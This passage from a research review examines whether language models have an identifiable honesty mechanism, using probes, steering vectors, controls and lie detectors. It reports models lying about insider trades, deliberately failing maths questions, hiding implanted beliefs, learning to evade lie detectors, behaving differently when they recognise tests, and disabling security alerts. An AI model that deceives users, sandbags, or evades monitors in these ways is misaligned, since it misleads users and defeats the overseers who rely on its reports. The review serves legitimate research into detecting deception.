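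The last experiment varied how much of the deceptive plan the prompt supplied. One prompt gave the agent the goal of preserving its gains and said that an honest report would forfeit them. Another also gave it the tactic of crediting the trade to public analysis. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. This is a reason not to treat instructed lies as a substitute for spontaneous ones, although a difference in how often models lie doesn't by itself show that the mechanism differs.

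These distinctions narrow earlier claims about the GPT-4 stock trader that hid its inside information. The simulation gave GPT-4 its role, the pressure to perform and the tip, and the researchers sampled its answers with substantial randomness. The experiment shows that GPT-4 can act deceptively without being told to, but not that it formed an aim of its own. Shkolnikov knows of no experiment that shows this, and leaves open whether the strategies came from the prompt or from training data.

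If honesty means saying what the model represents as true, a model acting as a trader is dishonest when it denies a tip it has just used, wherever its aim came from. But the source of the aim affects what the comparisons between settings test. Luikham's factory prompt supplies the fines, and *Four Bridges* supplies the score to maximise, so these tests compare lies the prompt tells the model to tell with lies the model chooses for a motive the prompt supplies. Lies whose motive came from training alone would be a third setting, and a direction that works in the other two might fail there.

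### Different representations for different types of deception

Spontaneous deception takes many forms. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on pairs of prompts in which the same factual statement follows an honest instruction in one and a deceptive instruction in the other. They wrote 16 versions of the instruction for types of deception such as bluffing, evasion, concealment and overt lying, and tested the probes in Gemma-2-9B on ten richer datasets.

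A generic probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe reached 0.721, a gain of 0.032 over the generic probe, while choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset gave 0.797, a gain of 0.108. The larger gain partly comes from choosing after seeing the results, since the best of 16 imperfect probes will look good on any dataset. When Natarajan and colleagues chose a probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, the same probe came first on both halves 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance. So some probes do work better on particular datasets, but less reliably than the 0.108 gain suggests.

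Results varied widely between datasets. The generic probe already scored 0.984 on a dataset of explicit persuasion games. On MASK questions about known facts it scored 0.374, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe built from instructions to lie under pressure scored 0.697 on the same questions. In the Boeing example, the generic probe flagged a truthful answer. It may have been responding to the conflict between the answer and the model's assigned role, since a loyal spokesperson would have lied.

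Natarajan and colleagues also compared the probes' scores on the same replies. The scores for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, tricks, false alarms and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85 with one another, while the counterfeiting probe did not group with the others. They interpret this as evidence of a small number of directions for deceptive intent rather than 16 separate ones. On new examples written for each type, the matching probe ranked among the best three in only 8 of 16 cases, and several types were easy for many probes to detect. Natarajan and colleagues accept that their probes may partly detect a signal common to many kinds of deception.

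All of this evidence is correlational. The researchers also trained the probes on text they had supplied, with instructions attached, so two probes may differ because their instructions differ, even if the model would lie in the same way in both cases. The results show that one linear detector performs unevenly across deception types, but not how many mechanisms produce the deception.

### One mechanism or a shared component

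Luikham's steering results are easiest to explain if the two kinds of lie share one component and instructed lies have a second. Suppose a model lies when s + i is above 0.5, where s is a signal present in every lie and i is present only when the prompt asks for one. Honest answers have (s, i) = (0, 0), spontaneous lies have (1, 0) and instructed lies have (1, 1). The spontaneous direction is (1, 0) and the instructed direction is (1, 1). Subtracting (1, 1) stops both kinds of lie. Subtracting (1, 0) stops spontaneous lies but leaves instructed ones at (0, 1), still above the threshold. This matches the main pattern in Luikham's table, where the spontaneous direction only partly suppressed instructed lies.

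A defender of the single-mechanism claim could point out that s + i is one quantity that determines every answer in this example. Flip rates can't refute that, but they can't establish it either, because the same flips would occur if instructed and spontaneous lies came from separate decisions and an instruction to be honest overrode both. A vector that imitates the instruction would then stop every lie, even though neither kind of lie had depended on it.

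The two accounts imply different results when a researcher removes a signal instead of adding one. If instructed and spontaneous lies depend on the same signal, holding it at its normal honest value should stop both. The closest test so far is the weakest setting in *Four Bridges*, which moved activations to the honest average and left two-thirds of the runs deceptive. That is some evidence against a single direction, but the method acted on one layer and may have missed other copies of the signal. Huan and colleagues removed the heads behind instructed lying but did not test whether this also stopped spontaneous lies.

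The current evidence suggests that several kinds of deception share a component, while other parts are specific to the instruction, the incentive or the form of the lie. The evidence for a shared component is strong in Luikham's model, where random directions had much weaker effects, and Merrill and Srivastava found attention heads that mattered across five situations in each of four models. The evidence for a single mechanism is weaker, because directions from one setting suppress lies in another unevenly, and the largest effects came from interventions that could have overridden whatever normally produces the lie.

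## Where truthfulness steering fails or changes other behaviour (specificity)

Steering strong enough to override whatever normally produces a lie can change much else in the model. An honesty intervention therefore has to be specific, changing little besides honesty, as well as effective. A steering vector must also be reliable, shifting the model's behaviour in the intended direction on nearly every input, rather than shifting it a long way on some and backwards on others.

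If a single mechanism governed honesty and a steering vector acted cleanly on it, the vector should be both reliable and specific to honesty. A vector can have only one of these properties. For example, making a model contradict every user reliably reduces sycophancy but is not specific to honesty. A vector that corrects half of a model's lies, makes the other half worse and changes nothing else is specific but unreliable.

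### A positive average can hide inputs pushed the wrong way

Researchers often measure steering on questions with two possible answers. For question i, let m_i be the score the model gives to the answer that shows the target behaviour, minus the score it gives to the other answer. The effect of steering on that question is

Δ_i = m_i(steered) − m_i(unsteered)

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards honesty on five invented questions, where a positive m means that the model prefers the honest answer.

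| Question | m before | Effect of steering | m after | Answer before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0 | +4.0 | +1.0 | Dishonest → honest |
| 2 | +1.0 | +2.5 | +3.5 | Honest → honest |
| 3 | −4.0 | +1.5 | −2.5 | Dishonest → dishonest |
| 4 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | Honest → dishonest |
| 5 | +3.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 | Honest → honest |

Steering corrected question 1 but spoiled question 4, so the model still gives three honest answers out of five. Two of the five questions moved towards the dishonest answer, even though the average m rose from −0.5 to +0.5, an average effect of +1.0. The averages alone would suggest that steering made the model honest.

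### How often steering moves inputs backwards

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, studied how the effect of steering varies from one input to the next. They steered two chat models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, using difference-of-means vectors. For each question, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to m. They call a question anti-steerable if its line slopes downwards, meaning that the vector pushes the model's answer the wrong way. In several datasets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable.

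Part of the variation between questions came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data so that the target answer was A as often as B, and Yes as often as No, but some vectors still worked much better when the target answer was B, and others when it was A. These biases explained a large share of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

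Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether better training prompts would make steering more reliable in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they contained the answer, an instruction or five worked examples, and steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets. All seven kinds raised the average score, but 29% to 43% of the test questions moved in the wrong direction, depending on the kind of prompt. The share for individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%, and at 50% a question was as likely to move in the wrong direction as in the right one.

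Most of these datasets do not concern honesty. Two of the 40 that Tan and colleagues used bear on it directly, TruthfulQA and a test of sycophancy. Most of the others come from a collection that a language model wrote to assess personality and attitudes. Braun and colleagues took their 36 datasets from the same collection and mention honesty only as an illustration. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work, gives examples of the questions. One offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Another, from a dataset on social engineering, asks whether the model would promise to communicate its true motives. That question comes closest to honesty, but the answer shows only what the model claims about itself, not whether the claim matches what the model represents as true.

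The figure of 29% to 43% shows that an average improvement is weak evidence of a reliable effect, and that researchers who steer for honesty should report the share of inputs on which steering had the opposite effect. It does not estimate how often honesty vectors push a model towards lying.

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. The vectors generally kept working, but they transferred somewhat less well when the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 in the two models). This matters more for honesty than for personality, because a developer would want an honesty vector to work where the model has started to lie, and so behaves differently from before.

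### What predicts an unreliable vector

Braun found two properties of the training data that predict how well a vector will steer. The first is directional agreement, or how consistently the training examples point the same way. Each training pair gives a difference between the activation with the target answer and the activation with the other answer. The steering vector is the average of these differences, and directional agreement is their average cosine similarity to that vector.

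Suppose two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, because most of each difference is in the second coordinate, which cancels out in the average.

The other property is how well the two classes separate along the steering vector. Braun measured this with the discriminability index,

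d' = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the two classes along the vector and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1, standard deviations of 0.5 give a d' of 4, and standard deviations of 2 give a d' of 1, with heavy overlap.

Across the 36 datasets, both properties were associated with larger steering effects and with fewer questions where steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Braun reports that both associations are statistically significant. Too little training data probably does not explain the bad vectors, because Braun used 250 pairs, and for most datasets a vector built from only 150 had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. Braun concludes that steering fails where a single fixed vector is too simple to approximate how the model represents the behaviour. Braun tested only one 7-billion-parameter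 model on multiple-choice questions, so the two properties may not predict how well an honesty vector works on free text.

### Lost capability and coherence

Herbster and colleagues compared three ways of applying an honesty vector. The simplest adds the same vector to every token. The other two leave a token unchanged if its activation lies on the honest side of a boundary m, which comes from the classifier that found the direction. For tokens on the dishonest side, one method moves the activation to a fixed target. The other reflects it across the boundary:

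h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

where ρ is the activation's position along the unit direction v. Suppose m is 2 and α is 1. A token at −1 moves to 5, while a token at 1.5 moves only to 2.5. With a fixed target of 10, both would move to 10, so the second token would travel 8.5 units instead of 1.

All three methods made Llama-3.3-70B much more honest when its instructions told it to deflect questions about its own mistakes. A language model judged the replies and scored their coherence at about 87 to 89 out of 100. But adding the steering vector to every token lowered the model's scores on all three capability tests, which covered exam questions and open-ended requests, and stronger steering made the losses much worse. The mirror method lost the least. On one test, a judge compared steered replies with those of the unsteered model, so 50% would mean no loss. The mirror method won about 42% of the comparisons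 and the other two methods about 9%. The coherence scores did not show this difference, so a fluency check cannot replace a capability test.

The fixed-target method preserved capability when it steered Qwen towards honesty and when it steered either model towards compassion. It failed to do so when it steered Llama towards honesty, because Llama's activations for ordinary text lie near or below the honesty boundary. The method therefore treats answers to exam questions as dishonest and moves their activations a long way. This also suggests that position along the direction does not measure dishonesty alone. Herbster and colleagues fitted the boundary between honest and dishonest accounts of a past failure, so its location may not be meaningful for an answer about chemistry.

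The fixed-target method's large gains on the MASK benchmark and in the game Among Us are harder to interpret because the method also reduced the model's capability. In Among Us, the steered impostors may have played worse as well as lied less. The mirror method reduced capability much less but still raised Llama's MASK score to 75.5% and the other players' win rate to 80%. These gains are about four-fifths and two-thirds as large as the fixed-target method's, so lost capability probably explains only a minor part of the effect.

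In conversations of five to ten turns, all three methods kept the model honest or compassionate, but adding the vector to every token also made it repeat its own sentences and phrases the most. The mirror method added the least repetition.

### Doses that are too small or too large

The result of an intervention can depend on its strength. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. The candidate direction was the difference between the two versions' average activations. Zolfaghari added it to the version trained on correct answers and counted wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions.

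A pilot that used the same steering strength for every model had negligible or inconsistent effects, and in two of the seven runs the effect was exactly zero. The same strength is a larger change relative to the activations in some models than in others, because activations differ in length. At the layers Zolfaghari steered, the average length ranged from about 29 in Qwen2.5-7B to 126 in Gemma-2-9B.

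Zolfaghari then set the strength as a multiple of each model's average activation length and used 60 questions at each strength. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Positive strengths push towards the version trained on wrong answers.

| Strength | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 55% | 78% | 53% | 80% | 80% |

Pushes of −1 and +1 both raised the share of wrong answers by about 25 points, but they should have had opposite effects if the direction controlled honesty. Most of the steered Llama replies that Zolfaghari read were strings of repeated tokens, so the scoring method was classifying nonsense. In the other six runs, the strongest pushes in the two directions gave results within 5 points of each other, less than the sampling error of about 6.5 points.

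Zolfaghari draws no causal conclusion from these results. The calibrated doses were probably far too large. At the layer steered in Llama, the signal separating the two classes had a length of about 0.05, while the average activation had a length of about 31. If that signal is the gap between the class averages, the smallest dose was roughly 600 times that gap.

The direction may not have represented honesty. When Zolfaghari trained two models on random data unrelated to honesty, a probe could tell their activations apart almost perfectly. Rewording the questions also cut the honesty probe's AUROC from nearly 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59. The failure to steer is therefore weak evidence against an honesty mechanism in these models.

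### Controls for a specific effect

Several changes in behaviour can look like honesty. For example, stronger inference-time intervention raised the share of true answers on TruthfulQA by increasing caution. Each control in the table addresses a different rival explanation.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random directions at the same dose | Any disturbance of that size has the same effect |
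| The same vector reversed | The effect doesn't depend on which way the vector points |
| Unrelated traits, such as warmth or confidence | The vector changes the model's general manner |
| A dose curve | The effect exists at only one strength, or appears only when the text breaks down |
| A capability test | The model lies less because it does everything worse |
| Cases in which the honest answer is to agree | The vector makes the model contradict people |

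Random directions are an important control because some lies are unstable. In Luikham's experiment, intervening along random directions removed about a third of the model's unprompted fabrications. Tests of unrelated traits also matter because a benchmark of steering methods, cited by Herbster and colleagues, found that changing one trait often changes others.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, applied several of these controls to a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with false claims. Like Sadeghi and Becker, Luo and colleagues matched directions by how much they disturb the model on unrelated text, not by length. They measured the disturbance as

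κ = E[ KL(p(· | x) ‖ p_steered(· | x)) ]

where E is the average over neutral prompts x. The KL divergence is 0 if steering leaves the model's next-token predictions unchanged, and it grows as they change. They adjusted the strength of every direction until κ was between 0.09 and 0.11.

The real vector moved the score towards the truthful answer by an average of 4.23 over 128 questions. Luo and colleagues compared it with 320 directions from each of three families: fully random directions, random directions within the eight dimensions along which activations varied most, and vectors rebuilt from the real vector's training pairs after reversing each pair's difference with probability one half. They set a threshold of p < 0.01 in advance.

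| Comparison directions | Effect at the 95th percentile | Directions that beat the real vector | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Random within the main eight dimensions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Training pairs randomly reversed | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

The vector beat the first two families of comparison directions and narrowly failed against the third, which was made by reversing pairs at random. Random reversal does not remove the vector's own direction, and a quarter of the directions in that family had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the vector. All four directions that beat it were close copies, with cosine similarities above 0.8. The failure is weak evidence that the vector did nothing specific, because the third comparison could not distinguish it from similar directions.

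Fully random directions produced 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average. A random direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so these effects would average out to zero if they simply reversed with the direction. Some of the movement towards truthful answers therefore comes from disturbing the model, whatever the direction. The real vector's effect did depend on its direction, since reversing it moved the score by −3.90. Half the difference between the forward and reversed results, about 4.07, is the part of the effect that changes sign with the vector, and half their sum, about 0.17, is the part that does not.

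The experiment did not establish that this vector is the model's honesty direction. Directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the vector produced 73% of its effect. The vector also failed a worst-case test against all three families. Its seventh-lowest effect was −1.5, so at least seven of the 128 questions moved backwards by 1.5 or more, despite the large average gain. Luo and colleagues caution that they do not know how sensitive the worst-case test is, but a vector that steers towards French passed the full set of comparisons in two models.

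Luo and colleagues also checked whether the vector corrected facts or just opposed the user. They took 64 new facts and wrote two prompts for each, one with a user who was wrong and one with a user who was right. They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, scoring each model in two ways. Steering improved all four scores when the user was wrong, which is the result a sycophancy paper would normally report. When the user was right, it lowered three of the four by more than the permitted margin. Those three results are better explained by a tendency to contradict users than by a move towards honesty.

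Human ratings of free text differed from the results of the two scored tests. DeepSeek had failed both tests, but steering made it state the correct fact 17 points more often when the user was wrong, with no loss when the user was right. Qwen had passed one test but gained less than 2 points in the ratings. The conclusion therefore depended as much on the measure as on the model. The detailed comparison of directions covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, so its numbers may not carry over to other honesty vectors.

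### A poor vector or several mechanisms

The single-mechanism claim could still be true if an honesty vector steers unreliably, because the vector may be a poor way to control the mechanism. Tan and colleagues suggest that a behaviour may be unsteerable because the training data is weak, because the model does not represent the behaviour linearly, or because the behaviour is really several behaviours. Two hypothetical models show how hard it can be to choose between these explanations.

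In the first model, every answer depends on one honesty signal, h₁, and on a signal for the answer letter, h₂. The score for the honest answer is h₁ + h₂ when that answer is B and h₁ − h₂ when it is A. A researcher's vector, (1, 2), includes some of the letter signal, so adding it raises the score by 3 on B questions and lowers it by 1 on A questions.

The second model has two honesty mechanisms. Its score is h₁ when the model is told to lie, and h₂ when a user states an opinion. The researcher's vector is (3, −1), because h₂ happened to fall when h₁ rose in the training data. Adding the vector raises the score by 3 in the first setting and lowers it by 1 in the second. If the test questions divide evenly in both models, the two models have the same average effect and the same share of inputs whose score falls.

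Sorting the inputs that steering moved in the wrong direction would help distinguish the two explanations. The inputs would share an answer letter if the first is right and a reason to lie if the second is. The biases that Tan and colleagues found are of the first kind. They also found that datasets that were hard to steer in one language model tended to be hard to steer in the other (a rank correlation of 0.77), which suggests that much of the problem lies in how the questions define the behaviour. This evidence is not decisive, because two language models trained on similar text might divide a behaviour in the same way.

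A stronger test is to repair the vector by rebuilding it from cleaner data, trying other layers and matching the steering strength. In the first model, the vector (1, 0) improves every answer. In the second, (1, 0) has no effect on the opinion questions, which need a separate vector. If a single repaired vector works in both settings, it could still be a blend of two signals, such as (1, 1) in the second model. Removing h₁ alone would reveal the blend.

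Neither of Braun's predictors distinguishes contamination from multiple mechanisms, since both can scatter the training differences. Differences between vectors are also weak evidence of multiple mechanisms. Braun and colleagues used seven kinds of prompt to produce vectors for the same behaviour, and the vectors steered about equally well despite cosine similarities as low as 0.07. They may act through the same components, as Cheng and colleagues found for refusal vectors that pointed in quite different directions.

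Answer format, steering strength and the choice of boundary explain a good part of these failures, so much of the unreliability seen so far is more likely due to poor vectors than to several honesty mechanisms. Several mechanisms remain possible, because none of these studies repaired an honesty vector and then checked whether the inputs that still moved in the wrong direction shared a reason to lie.

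## What a verified mechanism would permit anyone to conclude about untested use

Suppose researchers found a candidate mechanism that passed all six tests in the standard of evidence. A developer would then want to know whether the model will be honest in situations nobody tested.

The existence of the mechanism doesn't settle that, because a mechanism that governs honesty can also make a model lie. In the earlier notation, d is +1 when the model decides to answer honestly and −1 when it decides to lie. The tests would therefore support a conditional conclusion: if d is +1 in a new setting, the model's answer there will match what the model represents as true. Four premises connect the tested settings to the new one:

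1. The new setting uses the same mechanism.
2. A value of +1 means the same thing there as it did in the tests.
3. No other part of the model produces misleading output while d is +1.
4. Training after the tests has left the mechanism in place.

A developer who was 90% sure of each of the four premises, and whose doubts about them were independent, would be only about 66% sure that all of them held (0.9⁴).

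### Whether the new setting uses the same mechanism

A model could answer ordinary questions through one mechanism and handle unfamiliar tasks, such as long ones, through another. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on a problem for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. The post is about unwanted actions in general, not lies in particular, but honesty tests could miss a new kind of failure in the same way.

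A researcher can check this premise without knowing whether the model's answer is honest, so the check would work even on questions the developer doesn't know the answer to, such as what an agent did overnight. If the answer is still t × d, removing d on prompts from the new setting should leave the model with no preference between TRUE and FALSE. If the model answers as confidently as before, something else is determining the answer, or a spare copy of the signal has taken over.

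Checking the mechanism in a new setting requires prompts from that setting. A developer could run the check on a sample of live use, but it would miss any setting too rare to appear in the sample.

### Whether the state keeps its meaning

A signal can control the answer in every tested setting and still represent something other than honesty. Suppose the signal, d, is +1 when the model is candid with whoever wrote its instructions. In every test, the researcher both writes the instructions and reads the answer, so d = +1 always goes with an honest answer and forcing d to −1 always produces a lie. In deployment, a shop writes the instructions and a customer reads the answers, so the model may mislead the customer on the shop's behalf while d stays at +1. The same confusion may explain why the deception probe flagged a truthful Boeing spokesperson.

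Researchers can test a rival meaning once they have thought of it, but they cannot rule out one that has not occurred to them. To test the rival in this example, they would have someone other than whoever wrote the instructions read the answer. Rivals are harder to find for intervention evidence than for probe evidence, because a rival meaning has to account for why changing the signal changes the answer.

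A developer can reduce the risk by not interpreting d when the activations in a new setting lie far from those in the tests. That rule would discard readings such as those from Herbster and colleagues' boundary, which classified Llama's answers to exam questions as dishonest.

### Whether another route can mislead

Holding d at +1 may have stopped every lie in the tests, but a model might have ways to mislead that it had no reason to use in any test. It could choose true statements that leave a false impression, or put a false entry in a file that its final report never mentions. It could also mislead by blindly agreeing with a user, since that changes t and leaves d at +1.

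A developer can test whether a model can learn to mislead people while its honesty mechanism still indicates honesty. One team trains copies of the model to do this, and a second team tries to catch those copies. If the first team failed repeatedly, that would be good evidence that such deception is hard to learn.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, identifies two weaknesses in contests of this kind. First, the team that builds the dishonest models has less computing power, data and freedom in training than frontier developers, so it may miss routes that full-scale training would find. Second, the team has to show that its models believe the opposite of what they say, which is itself a form of lie detection, so the contest can include only lies that some method already detects in at least one situation.

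### Whether later training leaves the mechanism in place

Companies keep training models after testing them. Ying and colleagues found that chat training seems to have moved sycophantic lies away from other falsehoods in Llama's activations. Further training could rearrange them again. Training can also put direct pressure on a mechanism that developers monitor. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that training with a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector, depending on the detector's accuracy and the training method.

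*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe. One of its four key claims is that the system's error rate will not drift past a set limit during deployment, even though training continues. An argument about honesty in untested use would need an equivalent claim.

There is some reason to think a mechanism may survive further training, since the error-detecting heads that Pandey studied kept much the same ranking through training that changed sycophancy a great deal. A developer can also check by repeating the tests after every update, which should take much less work than finding the mechanism. That is harder for a model that keeps learning while people use it, because no finished version exists to test.

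### Detectors on models with verified hidden beliefs

Nobody has a mechanism that passes every test, but lie detectors provide some evidence on whether internal signals keep their meaning in new settings. Cooney and colleagues wanted to test detectors on models that had learned to lie in training. Researchers often do this with model organisms, models that have a deliberately implanted behaviour. But a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim or learned the reply as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

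They therefore trained 13 organisms of their own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. The hidden behaviours included inventing academic citations about AI safety, deliberately failing maths questions asked in English, and acting on a secret belief that the user is a woman. For each one, the researchers described the behaviour in a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) and collected the base model's replies to a large set of questions. Another language model made small corrections to the replies, and the researchers then trained Qwen on the corrected versions without the system prompt.

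These models write out their reasoning before they reply, and Cooney and colleagues used that reasoning as evidence of belief. When a user asked one model whether it thought the user was male or female, it reasoned that it knew the user was female but should deny knowing, and then did so. The researchers discarded any reply whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

The researchers also checked whether the beliefs affected tasks unlike the training questions, such as translating a sentence into French, where the form of the verb depends on the speaker's gender. Among models that held a secret belief about gender, the older Qwen acted on it in 60% of cases and the newer one in 78%. Models that failed maths on purpose reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

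Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- A reasoning judge, which is another language model that reads the whole transcript, including the written reasoning.
- A reply probe, which reads activations over the model's reply. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed it.
- A Did-You-Lie probe, which is new. It asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activation at the yes-or-no answer.
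- An unrelated-questions classifier, which asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie and looks for a pattern in the model's answer probabilities.

The first test of the detectors used lies induced by a prompt, on trivia questions that each model could answer. The 31 open models had 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and a capability index.

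On the 13 organisms, the three detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse. The table compares their results with those for prompted lies in the corresponding base models. The accuracy figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
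| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The reasoning judge scored 0.82 on the organisms, but this result is partly an artefact, because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

Some of the drop comes from the cut-off, chosen so that each detector flagged 1% of replies to ordinary requests. If a detector's scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best cut-off. The reply probe could therefore have done much better than 0.52, but still far worse than 0.85.

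The detectors also failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues repeated the gender test by putting the original instructions in a prompt, with no extra training. The reply probe and the unrelated questions still did poorly, so they seem to be bad at detecting this type of lie whether the model is prompted or trained to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests its drop on the trained models comes from the training.

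An outdated probe direction doesn't explain that drop, because Cooney and colleagues fitted a new probe to each model organism, using prompted lies. The lies a model was trained to tell may be represented differently from the lies it tells on instruction, in which case the same probe reading would not mean the same thing for both. Or training may have taught the models to deny the behaviour without representing the denial as a lie when asked. Some of the labels would then be wrong, and some of the probe's apparent misses would be correct.

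These results are stronger evidence about existing detectors than about what a verified mechanism could do, since none of the detectors had passed an intervention test. All 13 organisms also come from two closely related models. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about model beliefs, such as a claim that, with at least 95% probability, a model does not believe it has a particular goal. They think detectors could more plausibly help as one of several tools in an audit, where a moderate signal is enough.

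### What twenty settings without a failure can show

A developer who doesn't want to rely on the four premises still has the record of passed tests. Suppose the developer draws n settings at random from a pool, and the mechanism fails in a fraction p of the pool. The chance of drawing n settings and seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

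p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a developer tests the mechanism in 20 settings drawn at random from a pool and it works in all of them, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 14% of the settings in the pool. Lowering that bound to 5% requires 59 settings without a failure, and lowering it to 1% requires 299. One failure among the 20 would raise the bound to about 22%.

A failure rate of 14% would be serious for a model in wide use. At that rate, a model used in ten new settings from the pool would fail in at least one of them about 78% of the time.

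The calculation also assumes that the settings are independent and that each test would reveal a failure if there were one. If the 20 settings were variations on four scenarios, and all the variations on a scenario passed or failed together, the developer would have only four independent results, and the bound would be 53%. If each test had a 50% chance of revealing a failure, the bound for 20 independent settings would double to 28%.

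The 14% bound doesn't apply to settings outside the pool. Suppose 30% of the settings in deployment are of kinds the pool doesn't contain. The mechanism could fail in all of them, so the bound on the overall failure rate is 0.7 × 0.14 + 0.3, or about 40%. Testing more settings from the same pool could never bring this bound below 30%.

A model may recognise that it is being tested, and this difference between tested and untested settings is hard to remove. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes how Anthropic translated the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 into text. Signs that the model recognised a test exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, although in most of them the model almost never mentioned this in its written reasoning. The model's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations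 of being tested, some misaligned behaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, with limited effects on other evaluations.

Models can behave better in deployment than in testing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what an evaluation tests for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

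### Conclusions a verified mechanism would support

A verified mechanism would let a developer choose test settings better than by drawing them at random. The developer could look for settings in which the activations at the mechanism are unlike those in earlier tests, or in which removing d has little effect on the answer. Conclusions about untested use drawn from earlier tests are most likely to be wrong in those settings.

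A verified mechanism would also make a runtime check possible, in which a program reads d while the model writes and flags replies where it points towards lying. Even a good check would produce many false alarms if lies are rare. When Cooney and colleagues replicated the published test of the reply probe and corrected a discrepancy in how the original code set the cut-off, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%. If a check with those rates read a million replies, 100 of which were lies, it would flag about 73 lies and 9,999 honest replies. Fewer than one in 100 flagged replies would be a lie, so the check would be useful for choosing replies to review more closely.

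Finally, the claim would yield predictions that could fail. Suppose the AI salesperson earns a reward for selling a cotton T-shirt to a customer who is allergic to cotton. If d governs honesty there, holding it at +1 should stop the model from calling the shirt polyester but should not change its answer when the shirt really is polyester. If the model still lies, either it doesn't use the mechanism in this setting or it has another route to lying. Recording these predictions before the test gives the claim a fair chance to fail, whereas choosing the direction after seeing the results does not.

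### Conclusions it would not support

Even if all four premises held, the model's answers could be false, because an honest model can be mistaken. An honest model also can't report what it doesn't represent. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has a harmful goal but isn't aware enough of it to report it, even if the model is honest.

The model could also mislead people by leaving things out. The definition of honesty used here concerns what a model says, and a model can say only true things while hiding an important fact.

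A model could be honest and still cause harm. OpenAI describes an agent that was told not to send Slack messages, took this to include monitoring notifications, and so disabled security alerts. An agent could disable alerts for this reason and report it with complete honesty.

Verifying the mechanism in one model would not carry over to the next version. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems in internal tests. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. A developer who had verified a mechanism in GPT-6 Astra would have had to test it again in the new model.

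### How developers use internal evidence

In AI safety, arguments from tests to deployment now have a standard form, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A verified honesty mechanism could support one claim in such an argument, and the four premises would have to be included as further claims with their own evidence.

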